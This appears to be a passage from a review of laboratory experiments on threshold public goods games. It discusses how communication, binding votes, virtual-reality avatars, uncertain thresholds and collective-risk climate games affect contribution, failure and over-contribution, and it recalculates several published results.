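Players waste least when they learn how much is still needed before they contribute. Cason and colleagues' students could see every pledge as it arrived, and campaigns without a bonus lost only 1.1% of the possible net benefit to excess contributions. Marks and Croson's groups could not see one another's contributions in advance and lost about 2% to 3%. Both experiments had a full refund and a step return of about 2. But 56.5% of the visible campaigns failed, compared with 46% of rounds in the groups whose members knew only their own values. The comparison is rough because the campaigns involved ten people instead of five and two projects at a time, but it shows that a visible total can nearly eliminate waste and still leave most of the welfare loss in place.

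In Marks and Croson's groups, preventing every surplus token would have saved about 3 tokens per round, but a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the failure rate would have cancelled that saving.

Information is most likely to cause failures when it reveals an unequal division that players cannot resolve, as the anonymous lists and visible endowments did. News of a slow start can also discourage people, as it did in Cason and colleagues' campaigns. When only a small amount is still needed, people may leave it to one another. Fixing the order of contributions or naming a person responsible for the last one would make it clear who should contribute.

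A report of last round's surplus can also make everyone cut back at once, as in the earlier example where four players had each given 6 tokens. An organiser could instead announce only that the project had succeeded, as Asher and colleagues did. The group would then have less reason to cut back, but would waste 4 tokens per round. Without a refund, eight or nine rounds of that waste would lose the group as much as the one failure it might prevent. The advice applies only to groups that keep paying for the same project, and only while the surplus stays small.

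## Experiments on discussion, voting and social presence

In the experiments on information, players knew only what the experimenter showed them about one another. People who share the cost of a lane or a roof can also talk, vote or meet before they pay. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for talking and weakest for meeting.

### Letting the group talk

In the 1983 experiments by van de Kragt and colleagues, strangers in groups of seven each received a promissory note for $5 and decided once, in secret, whether to give it or keep it. Everyone in the group received $10 if enough people gave, and the threshold was three givers in some groups and five in others. If too few gave, the givers lost their money. Of the groups that were not allowed to talk, 35% failed, and slightly more than half of the successful ones had more givers than they needed.

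Twelve other groups could talk before deciding. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989), a review co-written by all three original experimenters, reports that every group used the time to decide who would give. Ten groups named exactly the required number of people and two named more. Most groups drew lots, others asked for volunteers, and one tried to find out who needed the money most. All twelve groups received the bonus. In three of the ten groups that named the exact number, somebody who had not been named also gave.

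Each surplus giver cost the group $5. A failure cost it between $45 and $65, depending on the threshold and how many people had given. The silent groups therefore lost at least $16 on average to failure. Even if every silent group with surplus givers had two of them, the average loss to surplus giving across all the silent groups was only about $3.

Discussion eliminated the larger loss, but its effect on excess contributions is less certain. In three groups, people gave without being asked, and the two groups that named too many contributors probably had an excess too. Up to five of the twelve groups that talked therefore had an excess, compared with slightly more than half of the successful silent groups. This difference could easily be due to chance.

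An agreed list of contributors works because it picks out one of the game's many equilibria in which contributions exactly meet the threshold, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Van de Kragt and colleagues call the key property "criticalness", meaning that everyone on the list is necessary and they all know it.

Talking also made group members more predictable to each other. Caporael and colleagues report that the number of givers people expected varied 11 times as much in the silent groups as in the talking groups.

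The 1983 experimenters warned that unreasonable members become a greater problem as groups grow. If each person chosen to contribute keeps their word 98% of the time, everyone on a list of five will contribute 90% of the time, but everyone on a list of fifty will do so only 36% of the time. A large group would need to name a few reserves and accept some excess contributions.

### Talk and the list do different jobs

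The talking groups had both a conversation and a list, so the 1983 results cannot show which of them mattered. Caporael and colleagues also describe a 1986 follow-up that separated the two. Groups of nine needed five givers, and the amounts were still $5 and $10. In some groups, people drew poker chips from a bag, and only the five who drew blue ones could give. In others, anyone could give.

The experimenters let some of the groups without a list talk, but only before they knew how many givers they needed, because people who knew the number would have made a list. The experimenters said they would draw the number at random after the discussion, but rigged the draw so that it was always five. A last set of groups had only five members, all of whom had to give.

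The rates of giving and success determine how much each kind of group lost on average. A group of nine could earn at most $110, and a group of five at most $50.

| Condition | Share who gave | Groups that received the bonus | Loss to failure | Loss to excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list, no talk | 47% | 6 of 10 | $26–32 | $0–6 |
| No list, talk | 84% | 10 of 10 | 0 | $13 |
| List, no talk | 84% of those listed | 6 of 11 | $37 | 0 |
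| List and talk | 100% of those listed | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Five members, all needed, no talk | 64% | 0 of 5 | $41 | 0 |

Groups given a list of contributors but no chance to talk did no better than groups given neither. Most people on the list contributed, but a single refusal lost the group its bonus because nobody else was allowed to step in. Groups that could talk without a list always reached the threshold, but about 7.6 people contributed on average when five would have been enough. Groups with both a list and discussion lost nothing to failure or over-contribution.

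All five small groups failed, which surprised the experimenters because each member knew that everyone was needed. But a member who gave lost the $5 if anyone else held back. Feige's formula, which accounts for this risk, predicts a success rate of only 16% here, so five failures in a row are not very surprising.

### Giving when it seems unnecessary

Talking without a list led to over-contribution that insurance against a shortfall does not explain well. After deciding, participants estimated how many others would give. Nearly nine in ten of those who gave after talking without a list expected enough others to give to meet the threshold anyway, so by their own estimates their $5 was not needed.

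This is more consistent with people wanting to do their part than with people trying to cover a possible shortfall. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone who expects seven givers may still be unsure that there will be five. Caporael and colleagues also note that people use their own behaviour to predict what others will do. Those who had just given may therefore have raised their estimates of how many would give.

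Another version of the game removed the selfish reason to give. Each of the five people with a blue chip received the bonus only if the other four gave, so each earned $5 more by keeping the note, whatever the others did. Without discussion, 28% of them gave, compared with 24 out of 25 after a discussion.

Caporael and colleagues attribute this to group identity, which makes people value the welfare of those they see as members of their own group. They support this explanation with an experiment that had no threshold. They randomly split fourteen people into two groups of seven, and each person could keep $6 or turn it into $2 for each of six other people. When people believed the money would go to their own group, discussion raised giving from 38% to 79%. When they believed it would go to the other group, discussion made little difference.

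In some sessions, the experimenters announced after the discussion that the money would go to the other group after all. Giving fell from 79% to 59%, which was still about twice the rate without discussion. This might be because a sense of group identity lasted after the switch, or because people who had promised to give felt bound by their word. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but both suggest that discussion does more than convey information.

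### Yes-or-no messages and free conversation

If talk works by transmitting information, short messages should be enough. Economists call free, non-binding messages "cheap talk". Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy compared three kinds of cheap talk in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (2017), first released as the working paper *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Public Goods Games* (2015). Players were in groups of three, and everyone in a group benefited if at least two contributed. The cost of contributing varied between players, and each knew only their own.

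Before deciding, some groups exchanged a single message with two possible values, such as yes or no. Others chose a number from a longer list, and the rest could chat freely by text. Only free chat raised efficiency significantly.

An example suggests why one round of yes-or-no messages does not help much. Suppose a group of three needs two contributors, and each player says yes 60% of the time. Exactly two players say yes 43% of the time, and the group then knows what to do. All three say yes 22% of the time, and they have no way to decide who should drop out. The other 35% of the time, too few people volunteer. With free chat, a player can write "you two this time", and the others can answer.

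In an earlier experiment, *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) had already shown the limits of simple messages, also using groups of three that needed two contributors. Players paid close attention to the yes-or-no messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent, and messages are a poor guide when senders use them inconsistently.

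Players may also have a reason to mislead, since a player with a low cost gains by pretending it is high if the other two then pay. In *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, Chang (2020) proves for a model with private information that no equilibrium has informative messages when the good is public. If the organiser can exclude people who do not pay, enough rounds of talk can lead to an efficient outcome.

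Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy calculated the highest efficiency that each kind of message could support in their game if players lie whenever lying earns them more. Groups that could chat freely reached the limit for chat. The players in the 1983 experiments had an easier task. Giving cost everyone $5, and everyone knew it, so they had no private costs to misreport and only needed to agree on who would give.

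Groups of five in Alberti and Cartwright's study could exchange only lists of proposed contributions, and they still fell short of the threshold in about half of all rounds. Members could use the lists to propose how to split the total, but not to explain their proposals, object to others' or make promises.

### A binding vote

A group can also turn its proposals into a decision that binds everyone. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, tested this with 240 students in groups of five. Each player started with 25 tokens and could contribute up to 10 units to a project. If the group missed the threshold, each player lost their contribution and another 10 tokens. Players decided without knowing the threshold, which the computer drew from the whole numbers between 16 and 24.

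With a threshold like this, the best plan is to contribute the full 24 units. Each unit from the sixteenth to the twenty-fourth raises the chance of success by one ninth, which is worth about 5.6 tokens to the group, and usually costs about one token. A group can therefore choose deliberately to give 24, even though this is 4 units more than necessary on average. Giving only 20 would save 4 tokens but lose about 22 on average in penalties.

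In some groups, each player proposed a list of what everyone should contribute, and the group then voted. If all five voted for the same list, it became binding. If they failed to agree within ten rounds, nobody contributed anything. In other groups, players voted on the total contribution and then on how to divide it. Groups without a vote played the ordinary game ten times and could see every member's contribution after each round.

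In half the groups, a unit cost one token for every player. In the other half, it cost 1.25 tokens for three of the players and 0.77 for the other two.

| Costs | How the group decided | Success rate | Average total | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Vote on lists | 100% | 24.0 | 20.2 |
| Equal | Vote on total, then shares | 88% | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| Equal | No vote, ten rounds | 30% | 11.4 | 16.3 |
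| Unequal | Vote on lists | 88% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Unequal | Vote on total, then shares | 88% | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Unequal | No vote, ten rounds | 63% | 20.2 | 17.9 |

The vote made the largest difference when costs were equal. Without a vote, equal-cost groups saved 12.6 tokens per round compared with a group that contributed 24 units, but lost an average of 35 tokens per round to penalties. Their contributions fell over the ten rounds, and in the last round only two of the eight groups reached the threshold.

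When costs were unequal, the advantage of voting was smaller. Six of the eight groups without a vote reached the threshold in the last round, compared with seven of the eight that voted on lists, and the difference was not statistically significant. Feige and colleagues suggest that several ideas of fairness were available, so players could reduce their contributions somewhat without provoking the others. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and it runs against the usual finding that inequality makes coordination harder.

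Only one of Feige and colleagues' 32 voting groups failed to agree on any contribution. Alberti and Cartwright's groups also needed unanimous agreement, but they usually failed in their early rounds. The results probably differ because each of Alberti and Cartwright's rounds counted, while Feige and colleagues' groups had up to ten attempts at a single decision.

Groups took longer to agree when costs were unequal. Among groups that voted on lists, six of the eight with equal costs agreed within two rounds of voting, but only one of the eight with unequal costs did.

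The groups with unequal costs also accepted a lower joint payoff to be fair. That payoff would have been highest if the two low-cost players had given 10 units each and the others just over one unit each. Instead, 14 of the 16 voting groups chose contributions that gave everyone the same payoff, and the other two came very close. For a total of 24 units, each low-cost player gave about 6.2 units and each high-cost player 3.8, which cost each player 4.8 tokens. Equalizing payoffs reduced the group's expected total payoff from 104.6 to 101 tokens. No group chose equal contributions.

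An unequal division is hard to pass when every member has a veto, and Feige and colleagues expect less equality under majority rule. They also caution that a vote may achieve less if it is not binding, as with countries' pledges in climate negotiations. The laboratory computer collected the agreed contributions automatically, whereas a residents' association that votes for a levy still has to collect it.

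Voting does not always remove the threshold problem. Feige notes in his dissertation that many votes are threshold games themselves, since a proposal passes only if enough people support it.

### Meeting a partner in virtual reality

Meeting one another might help people coordinate, even if they do not talk or vote. Chessa, Chessa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* with 188 people in Genoa, who took part in pairs. The members of each pair arrived at different places, sat in separate rooms and put on virtual-reality headsets.

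In a virtual copy of the seaside town of Positano, each participant first sorted shells and fish into two bins. In 47 pairs, the partners sorted together and saw each other as avatars, computer-generated figures that followed their movements. They could wave or gesture but not speak. In the other 47 pairs, each partner sorted alone.

Each participant then had five minutes to clear a room of 56 pieces of waste, without seeing their partner. They could put a piece into a black bin for unsorted waste and earn €0.20, or into the correct recycling bin and earn €0.10. A piece in the wrong recycling bin earned nothing. If the two partners together recycled at least 84 of their 112 pieces correctly, each received €10. Anyone who cleared the whole room received another €3.

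Recycling a piece correctly is therefore a contribution that costs €0.10 in forgone earnings. The threshold is 84 pieces, the equal share is 42, and the step return is about 2.4. If both partners clear their rooms without mistakes, the pair earns the following amounts:

| Correctly recycled | Black bin | Pair's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | €28.40 |
| 83 | 29 | €20.10 |
| 84 | 28 | €40.00 |
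| 112 | 0 | €37.20 |

Missing the threshold by one piece costs the pair €19.90, while the largest possible excess costs €2.80.

Chessa and colleagues report that a player can earn up to €26.40 by recycling only 28 pieces while the partner recycles all 56. The correct figure is €21.40, made up of €5.60 from the black bin, €2.80 from recycling and €13 in bonuses. The difference equals the €5 show-up fee, which their other payoffs leave out.

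Every exact division earns the pair €40. Because of the error, an unequal division that gives one player €26.40 and the other €18.60 seems to earn more than the equal one, and they conclude that the equal division does not maximise welfare.

### Why the pairs who had met earned more

Pairs who had met as avatars earned €33.01 on average, and the others €28.91. Chessa and colleagues think the pairs who had met earned more because they coordinated better and over-contributed less, meaning they did less unnecessary recycling.

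Excess contributions cannot explain the whole gap of €4.10, because they can cost a pair at most €2.80. The maximum average loss is lower still, because only pairs that reached the threshold could have an excess, and only 20 of the 47 pairs who had not met did so. If all 20 had recycled all 112 pieces, the average loss to excess across the 47 pairs would have been €1.19.

Success explains most of the gap. Among the pairs who had met, 28 of 47 reached the threshold, eight more than among the others. Each success was worth €20 to the pair, so the additional successes raised average earnings by €3.40. The remaining €0.70 also has little to do with excess:

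| Source | Difference per pair |
|---|---|
| More pairs reached the threshold | €3.40 |
| More pieces in the black bin | €0.30 |
| More pieces correctly recycled | €0.20 |
| Remainder, probably the bonus for clearing the room | €0.20 |
| Total | €4.10 |

The last amount matches what the pairs would have gained if three more people had cleared their rooms.

The pairs who had met did not contribute less, either. They correctly recycled 41.9 pieces per person, compared with 40.9 for the others. This difference is not statistically significant and disappears once the analysis accounts for age, gender, nationality and experience with virtual reality.

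Chessa and colleagues base their interpretation partly on how many pieces people put in the black bin. People who had met their partner put in about 0.8 more, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grows to 2 pieces and becomes clearly significant only when the analysis controls for how strongly people felt that their partner was present. But meeting the partner raised this feeling from 1.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale.

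Holding constant whether people felt accompanied undoes the random assignment. The analysis then compares people who met an avatar and still felt alone with people who met nobody and still felt accompanied. Both are unusual within their own group and may differ in other ways that affect how they sort waste.

An analysis of individual pieces gives the authors' reading more support. Without holding the feeling of presence constant, the odds that a piece went into a recycling bin instead of the black one were less than half as high among people who had met. But people rarely used the black bin. The reported figures imply that participants put only 337 of the 8,962 pieces they placed there, or about 1.8 each, compared with 14 each in an equal and exact split. So few pieces cannot account for much of the gap in earnings.

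### Time and skill

Most participants seem to have recycled as much as they could. The published averages imply that a typical person recycled 41 pieces correctly, put 4 in the wrong recycling bin and 2 in the black bin, and left 8 unsorted when time ran out. The average pair therefore recycled about 83 pieces correctly, just below the threshold of 84. Many pairs must have been close enough for a few pieces to decide the outcome.

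Trying to avoid an excess would also have been a poor strategy. Recycling one more piece cost a player €0.10, so it was worthwhile if it raised the chance of the €10 bonus by more than one percentage point. Individual results varied by about ten pieces, so if a player needed a roughly average performance from the partner, one more piece raised the chance of success by about four percentage points. Players who could not see their partner's progress therefore had good reason to keep recycling.

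People also became less likely to recycle as the five minutes passed. Chessa and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to avoid over-contributing, although they also mention time pressure. Time pressure is the simpler explanation, because participants saw nothing of their partner's work that could have revealed over-contribution.

Skill with the equipment mattered more than meeting the partner. People who rated the virtual environment one point more natural and responsive on a seven-point scale correctly recycled about four more pieces. Men recycled more than women. Italians recycled more than people of other nationalities, perhaps because the bins resembled those used in Italy.

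Pairs in both conditions earned less on average than the €28.40 that two people would have earned by throwing everything into the black bin. Without show-up fees, pairs earned about €23 if they had met and €19 if they had not. The reported averages must include both show-up fees, since the payments for pieces and bonuses add up to about €23 at most for the pairs who had not met.

### Whether meeting helped

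Meeting as avatars may have helped more pairs reach the threshold, which would be more useful than a small reduction in excess contributions. The success rate was 60% for pairs who had met and 43% for the others, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The paper's one-sided test for an improvement gives p = 0.074, and a two-sided test gives about 0.15. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of 3 percentage points in the success rate to a gain of 37.

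The difference in earnings is significant only in a one-sided test, and it depends largely on the same eight additional successes. Chessa and colleagues had preregistered, among other hypotheses, that meeting would increase correct recycling and success, but the regressions supported neither prediction. The researchers turned to the black bin and joint earnings after those results.

It is also unclear why meeting would have helped. The avatars did not show what the partner gave, as a named list of contributions would. Seeing a real person might have made participants try harder, but then they should have recycled noticeably more. The practice task also differed between the two conditions, since some people shared a pile of shells and fish and others had their own.

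To detect a difference of 17 percentage points reliably, an experiment would need about 130 pairs in each condition, almost three times as many as in Genoa. Testing whether over-contribution falls would require a different task, in which most people can easily recycle more than their share. The experimenters would also have to report how far each successful pair exceeded the threshold, which Chessa and colleagues do not do.

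## Experiments with an uncertain threshold or a risk of collective loss

People sometimes have to contribute without knowing the threshold. A contractor may give an estimate instead of a fixed price, for example, and nobody knows exactly how much warming would make the polar ice sheets collapse. Unlike uncertainty about the other players, this uncertainty would remain even if everyone announced a contribution and kept to it.

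### How wide the range is

Suppose the threshold in the four-player example is equally likely to be any whole number from 18 to 22, and the players learn it only after contributing. Each token from the eighteenth to the twenty-second raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 tokens to the player who gives it. A total of 22, such as 5, 5, 6 and 6, is therefore an equilibrium. Since the threshold averages 20, the group gives 2 tokens too many on average, and its welfare is 58 instead of the 60 possible with a known threshold of 20. The extra tokens protect the group against a high threshold. If it gave only 20, it would fail 40% of the time and its welfare would average 44.

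If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 30, an extra token raises the chance of success by only 4.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.48 tokens to its giver and 1.9 to the group. Each player then does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, as in the linear game, although the group would do best by giving 30 tokens, which guarantees success.

| Total contributed | Average welfare, threshold 18–22 | Average welfare, threshold 10–30 |
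|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 32 |
| 18 | 30 | 39 |
| 20 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 | 58 | 43 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 |

With the wide range, a group that gives between 1 and 18 tokens does worse than one that gives nothing.

If the threshold can take *w* equally likely values, an extra token is worth 10/*w* to its giver and 40/*w* to the group. Players will contribute enough to guarantee that the threshold is met as long as there are no more than ten possible values. Among ranges centred on 20, 16–24 meets this condition with nine values, but 15–25 has eleven and does not. With wider ranges, the group needs a way to bind its members, such as the vote that Feige and colleagues tested.

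Uncertainty can also raise contributions. If the good were worth 25 tokens to each player, an extra token would be worth 1.19 tokens to its giver even with a threshold range of 10 to 30, and the players could sustain a total of 30 instead of 20. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2006 theoretical paper by McBride in which a wider range also increases giving when the good is valuable enough and reduces it otherwise.

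### Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line

Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to climate treaties in 2013. When countries know the threshold and the loss from crossing it is large, the danger deters them from reducing their contributions, so they only need to coordinate. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty would remove this deterrent and tested the prediction with 500 students in Magdeburg.

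The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. The threshold was either 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a range centred on 150. If the group fell short, each member lost €15. Each member also received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, whether or not it reached the threshold.

An expensive chip costs its giver 95 cents after the 5 cents it returns. If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, the chip reduces the giver's expected loss by €15/*w*, which exceeds 95 cents only when *w* is below 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted success for the range 145–155, which is 10 chips wide, and failure for 140–160, which is 20 chips wide. In every treatment, it was in the group's interest to contribute enough to rule out the loss.

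Before contributing, each student proposed a group total and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, they played once for money.

| Threshold | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
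| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. With the slightly wider range of 140–160, no group had any chance, because the highest total was 139.

In the 145–155 treatment, ten players also could not split 155 chips equally. The most common contribution was 16, and if everyone had given that, the group would have collected 5 chips more than the highest possible threshold.

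Pledges stayed high even when contributions fell. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, students pledged 15.8 chips on average but gave 7.7. The most common contribution was 10, the number of cheap chips each student had. Even if they had given only cheap chips, they would have lost about €0.80 each on average, which would have been taken from a separate €20 fund. Contributing enough to be sure of reaching the threshold would have left each of them with €10. In the 140–160 treatment, groups contributed at least 17 expensive chips on average. Each of these cost the group 50 cents more than it returned, so players lost money by trying and failing to reach the threshold.

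The treatments with a threshold of 150 and of 100–200 came from Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. That earlier study also varied the size of the loss, and uncertainty about it did not reduce cooperation. This fits the theory. If the good in the four-player example were equally likely to be worth 5 or 15 tokens, it would still be worth 10 on average, and a player who dropped out of an exact division would still lose all of it.

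### When one member can spoil the result

In the standard game, one member's extra tokens can make up for another's missing ones. Other public goods, which economists call weakest-link goods, depend on the smallest contribution. If ten farmers each build a stretch of the same dyke, the lowest stretch determines whether the land floods.

In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared pooled and weakest-link goods with 580 students in Vienna, using a design close to Barrett and Dannenberg's. In groups that pooled their contributions, the threshold was 150 tokens, a random number from 140 to 160, or one from 100 to 200. In weakest-link groups, each of the ten members had to give a minimum amount, which was 15 tokens, a random number from 14 to 16, or one from 10 to 20. Each student decided twice with no feedback in between, first without communication and then,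 in a new group, after seeing everyone's proposals and pledges.

| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Pooled contributions | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, no pledges | 30% | 30% |
| Known threshold, pledges | 60% | 90% |
| Narrow range, pledges | 74% | 46% |
| Wide range, no pledges | 37% | 2% |
| Wide range, pledges | 50% | 15% |

Uncertainty clearly harmed only the weakest-link groups. In theory these groups had an advantage, because the smallest contribution determines the chance of success, so every member is pivotal. If nine members give 16 tokens and the tenth gives 15, the chance of success falls for everyone. Any common contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is therefore an equilibrium, even with the wide range.

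Average contributions were about the same with and without uncertainty, but more people gave very little under uncertainty. With the wide range, 5% of weakest-link players gave nothing, and 40% of weakest-link groups had no chance of success. If each of ten members has a 5% chance of giving nothing, the share of groups with at least one such member is also 40%.

Pledges improved results in every treatment. People generally pledged more than they had given in the round without communication, and then mostly kept their pledges. The improvement was largest for weakest-link groups with a known threshold, where members had to match one another and had no reason to give less than the others.

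Carlsson and colleagues found no significant effect of uncertainty in the pooled groups, which they describe as a sharp contrast with Barrett and Dannenberg's results. They suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg's practice rounds may have taught students not to trust pledges. Another difference is that an expensive token cost €0.50 in Vienna instead of €1. At that cost, the formula for the dividing line gives 33 tokens instead of 15.8 and so predicts that groups can succeed with the range of 140–160, as they did.

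The results for the range of 100–200 do conflict, because theory predicts collapse in both experiments. But the lower token price in Vienna also weakened the incentive to hold back. After subtracting the 5 cents returned and the 15 cents of reduced expected loss, an expensive token cost its giver 30 cents in Vienna and 80 cents in Magdeburg. Surplus tokens cost the Vienna groups nothing, since each returned 50 cents to the group.

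### Private information about the threshold

In these experiments, everyone in a group knew the same range. *Crossing the Point of No Return* (Fischbacher, Güth and Levati, 2011) studied groups whose members had different information. The experimenters gave each of four players a number from 3 to 8, and the threshold was the sum of the four numbers. If everyone contributed their own number, the group would hit the threshold exactly, even though nobody knew what it was.

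Falling short of the threshold cut all earnings by 9% in some groups and by 50% in others. With the 50% penalty, contributing one's own number is an equilibrium, whether players know only their own number or all have the same one. The 384 participants gave more when the penalty was large, but many were unwilling to give what was needed, particularly when the numbers were private. This may be because a player who draws an 8 can expect the others to have about 5.5 on average, and thinks it unfair to pay so much more than they do.

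### The collective-risk game

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game, in which players know the threshold but not whether they will lose their money if they miss it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players start with €40 each and give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If they collect €120, they keep whatever they have left, and the experimenters spend the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If they collect less, they lose everything with a known probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

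Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove which outcomes are equilibria for players who maximise their average payoff, at any risk below 100%. As in the standard game, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, and a total above the threshold is never one. Whether contributions that exactly meet the threshold are an equilibrium depends on *p*, the risk of losing everything. A player who gives *x* euros toward a total of exactly €120 keeps 40 − *x*. The best alternative is to give nothing and keep €40 with probability 1 − *p*. Giving *x* is at least as good if *x* is no more than 40*p*.

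Six players who give €120 give €20 on average, so this condition can hold for all of them only if *p* is at least one half. The same number separates the cases in which reaching the target is worthwhile for the group. The group's average earnings are as follows:

| Total collected | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €216 | €120 | €24 |
| €118 | €110 | €61 | €12 |
| €120 | €120 | €120 | €120 |
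| €140 | €100 | €100 | €100 |

In this game, a group can lose welfare by meeting the threshold exactly, which cannot happen in the standard game when the step return is above 1. At a 10% risk, a group that collects exactly €120 earns on average €96 less than a group that gives nothing.

People responded to the risk but did not always reach the best outcome. None of Milinski's groups reached the target at a 10% risk, and only about half did at 90%. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out that most groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst possible result. At a 90% risk, though, the extra loss from a near miss is smaller than in the standard game, because the players would probably have lost the money they gave anyway. On average, a group that collects €118 earns about €12 less than one that collects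 nothing and €108 less than one that collects €120.

### Rich players, poor players and pledges

In 2011, Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues ran an experiment on groups that begin the game with an unequal division that somebody has to correct (summarised in Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). For the first three rounds, a computer made three of the six players give the maximum and the other three give nothing. In the last seven rounds, all six chose for themselves.

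With Milinski's amounts, three players would then have €28 left and the others €40, and the group would still need €84. If everyone gave a further €14 in total, the poor players would end with €14 and the rich ones with €26. For everyone to end with the same amount, the rich would have to give €20 each and the poor €8. Without communication, the rich players kept giving much less than the poor. When players could announce twice how much they intended to give in total, groups were much more likely to reach the target. The rich used their pledges to signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor trusted them.

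Later experiments with inequality also found that poorer players contribute a large share, as Wang and colleagues found in their unequal pairs. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the six players started with between €20 and €60 each. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports disproportionate contributions by the poor in the same kind of game.

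Non-numerical messages can also be useful. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better outcomes when players could share how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders did not change their behavior, but cooperative players kept giving for longer when the group fell behind.

### Known, uncertain and ambiguous thresholds

Dannenberg and colleagues ran the ten-round game with 300 students and made the threshold uncertain. They replaced the 90% risk of losing everything with a certain loss of 90% of a player's remaining money, which keeps the average loss the same. Players could propose a group total before rounds 1 and 6, and they saw every member's contributions after each round.

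When the threshold was €120, all ten groups reached it, and seven hit it exactly. For the other 40 groups, the threshold was drawn from the multiples of €20 between €0 and €240. In two treatments, the players knew the probabilities, which were either equal for all 13 values or highest for €120. The other two treatments involved ambiguity, meaning that the players did not know the probabilities. In one, twelve participants each secretly added a ball to the set from which the threshold was drawn. In the other, a participant in another room spread 50 balls over the possible values without knowing their purpose. The experimenters did not know the resulting probabilities either.

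| Threshold | Groups that collected at least €120 |
|---|---|
| €120, known | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain, €120 most likely | 2 of 10 |
| Uncertain, all values equally likely | 2 of 10 |
| Ambiguous, based on the distribution with €120 most likely | 1 of 10 |
| Ambiguous, spread by one participant | 0 of 10 |

With 13 equally likely thresholds, the group would have earned the most on average by collecting €100, because the more the players gave, the less money they had left to protect. Collecting less than €120 was therefore not always a mistake. Even with perfect coordination, the group would have earned €72 on average, compared with €120 when it knew the threshold, so much of the harm from uncertainty was unavoidable.

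Most groups nevertheless gave less than they had planned. Proposals were close to €120 in every treatment, but only one of the 40 groups without a known threshold collected the amount its members had proposed. The evidence that ambiguity is worse than known probabilities is weaker. Contributions were lower and more erratic under ambiguity, but the number of groups that reached €120 differed by only one or two.

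When the threshold was ambiguous or all values were equally likely, groups that contributed more at the start tended to contribute more later. The group that gave the least contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the best group in the same treatment contributed €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Totals were also higher in these treatments when members shared the cost more equally. Both are correlations, and generous groups may have contained more generous people. But 31% of all participants said afterwards that they had cut their contributions after seeing others give little, while 6% said they had raised them after seeing others give a lot.

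### Early warning signals

Scientists may be able to locate a climate threshold more precisely as the world approaches it. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that an early warning would help only if it greatly narrowed the range of possible thresholds, but their groups knew the final range from the start and played only once. Hurlstone and colleagues tested 240 people at the University of Western Australia in a game where the warning arrived partway through.

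Players in the ten-round game each had $40 and could make proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 240. Before round 6, some of these groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

| Information about the threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
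|---|---|---|
| $120, known | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning had no detectable effect. The narrow one clearly raised contributions in the last five rounds (p = 0.002). Groups given the narrow warning also avoided the loss more often, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Each treatment had only ten groups. The groups that knew the threshold played after the others and were not randomly assigned, so comparisons with them are slightly less secure.

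After the narrow warning, a contribution of $22 per player would have removed the danger completely, but only two of the ten groups collected the $132 needed. A group that collected $120 would have earned $66 on average, while one that collected $132 would have kept $108 for certain. As with the wide range in the four-player example, the players had a selfish reason to stop short of this total. Close to $132, an extra dollar is worth about $4 to the group but only about 70 cents to the player who gives it. Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts a total of $125 if players act in their own interest, almost exactly what the groups gave.

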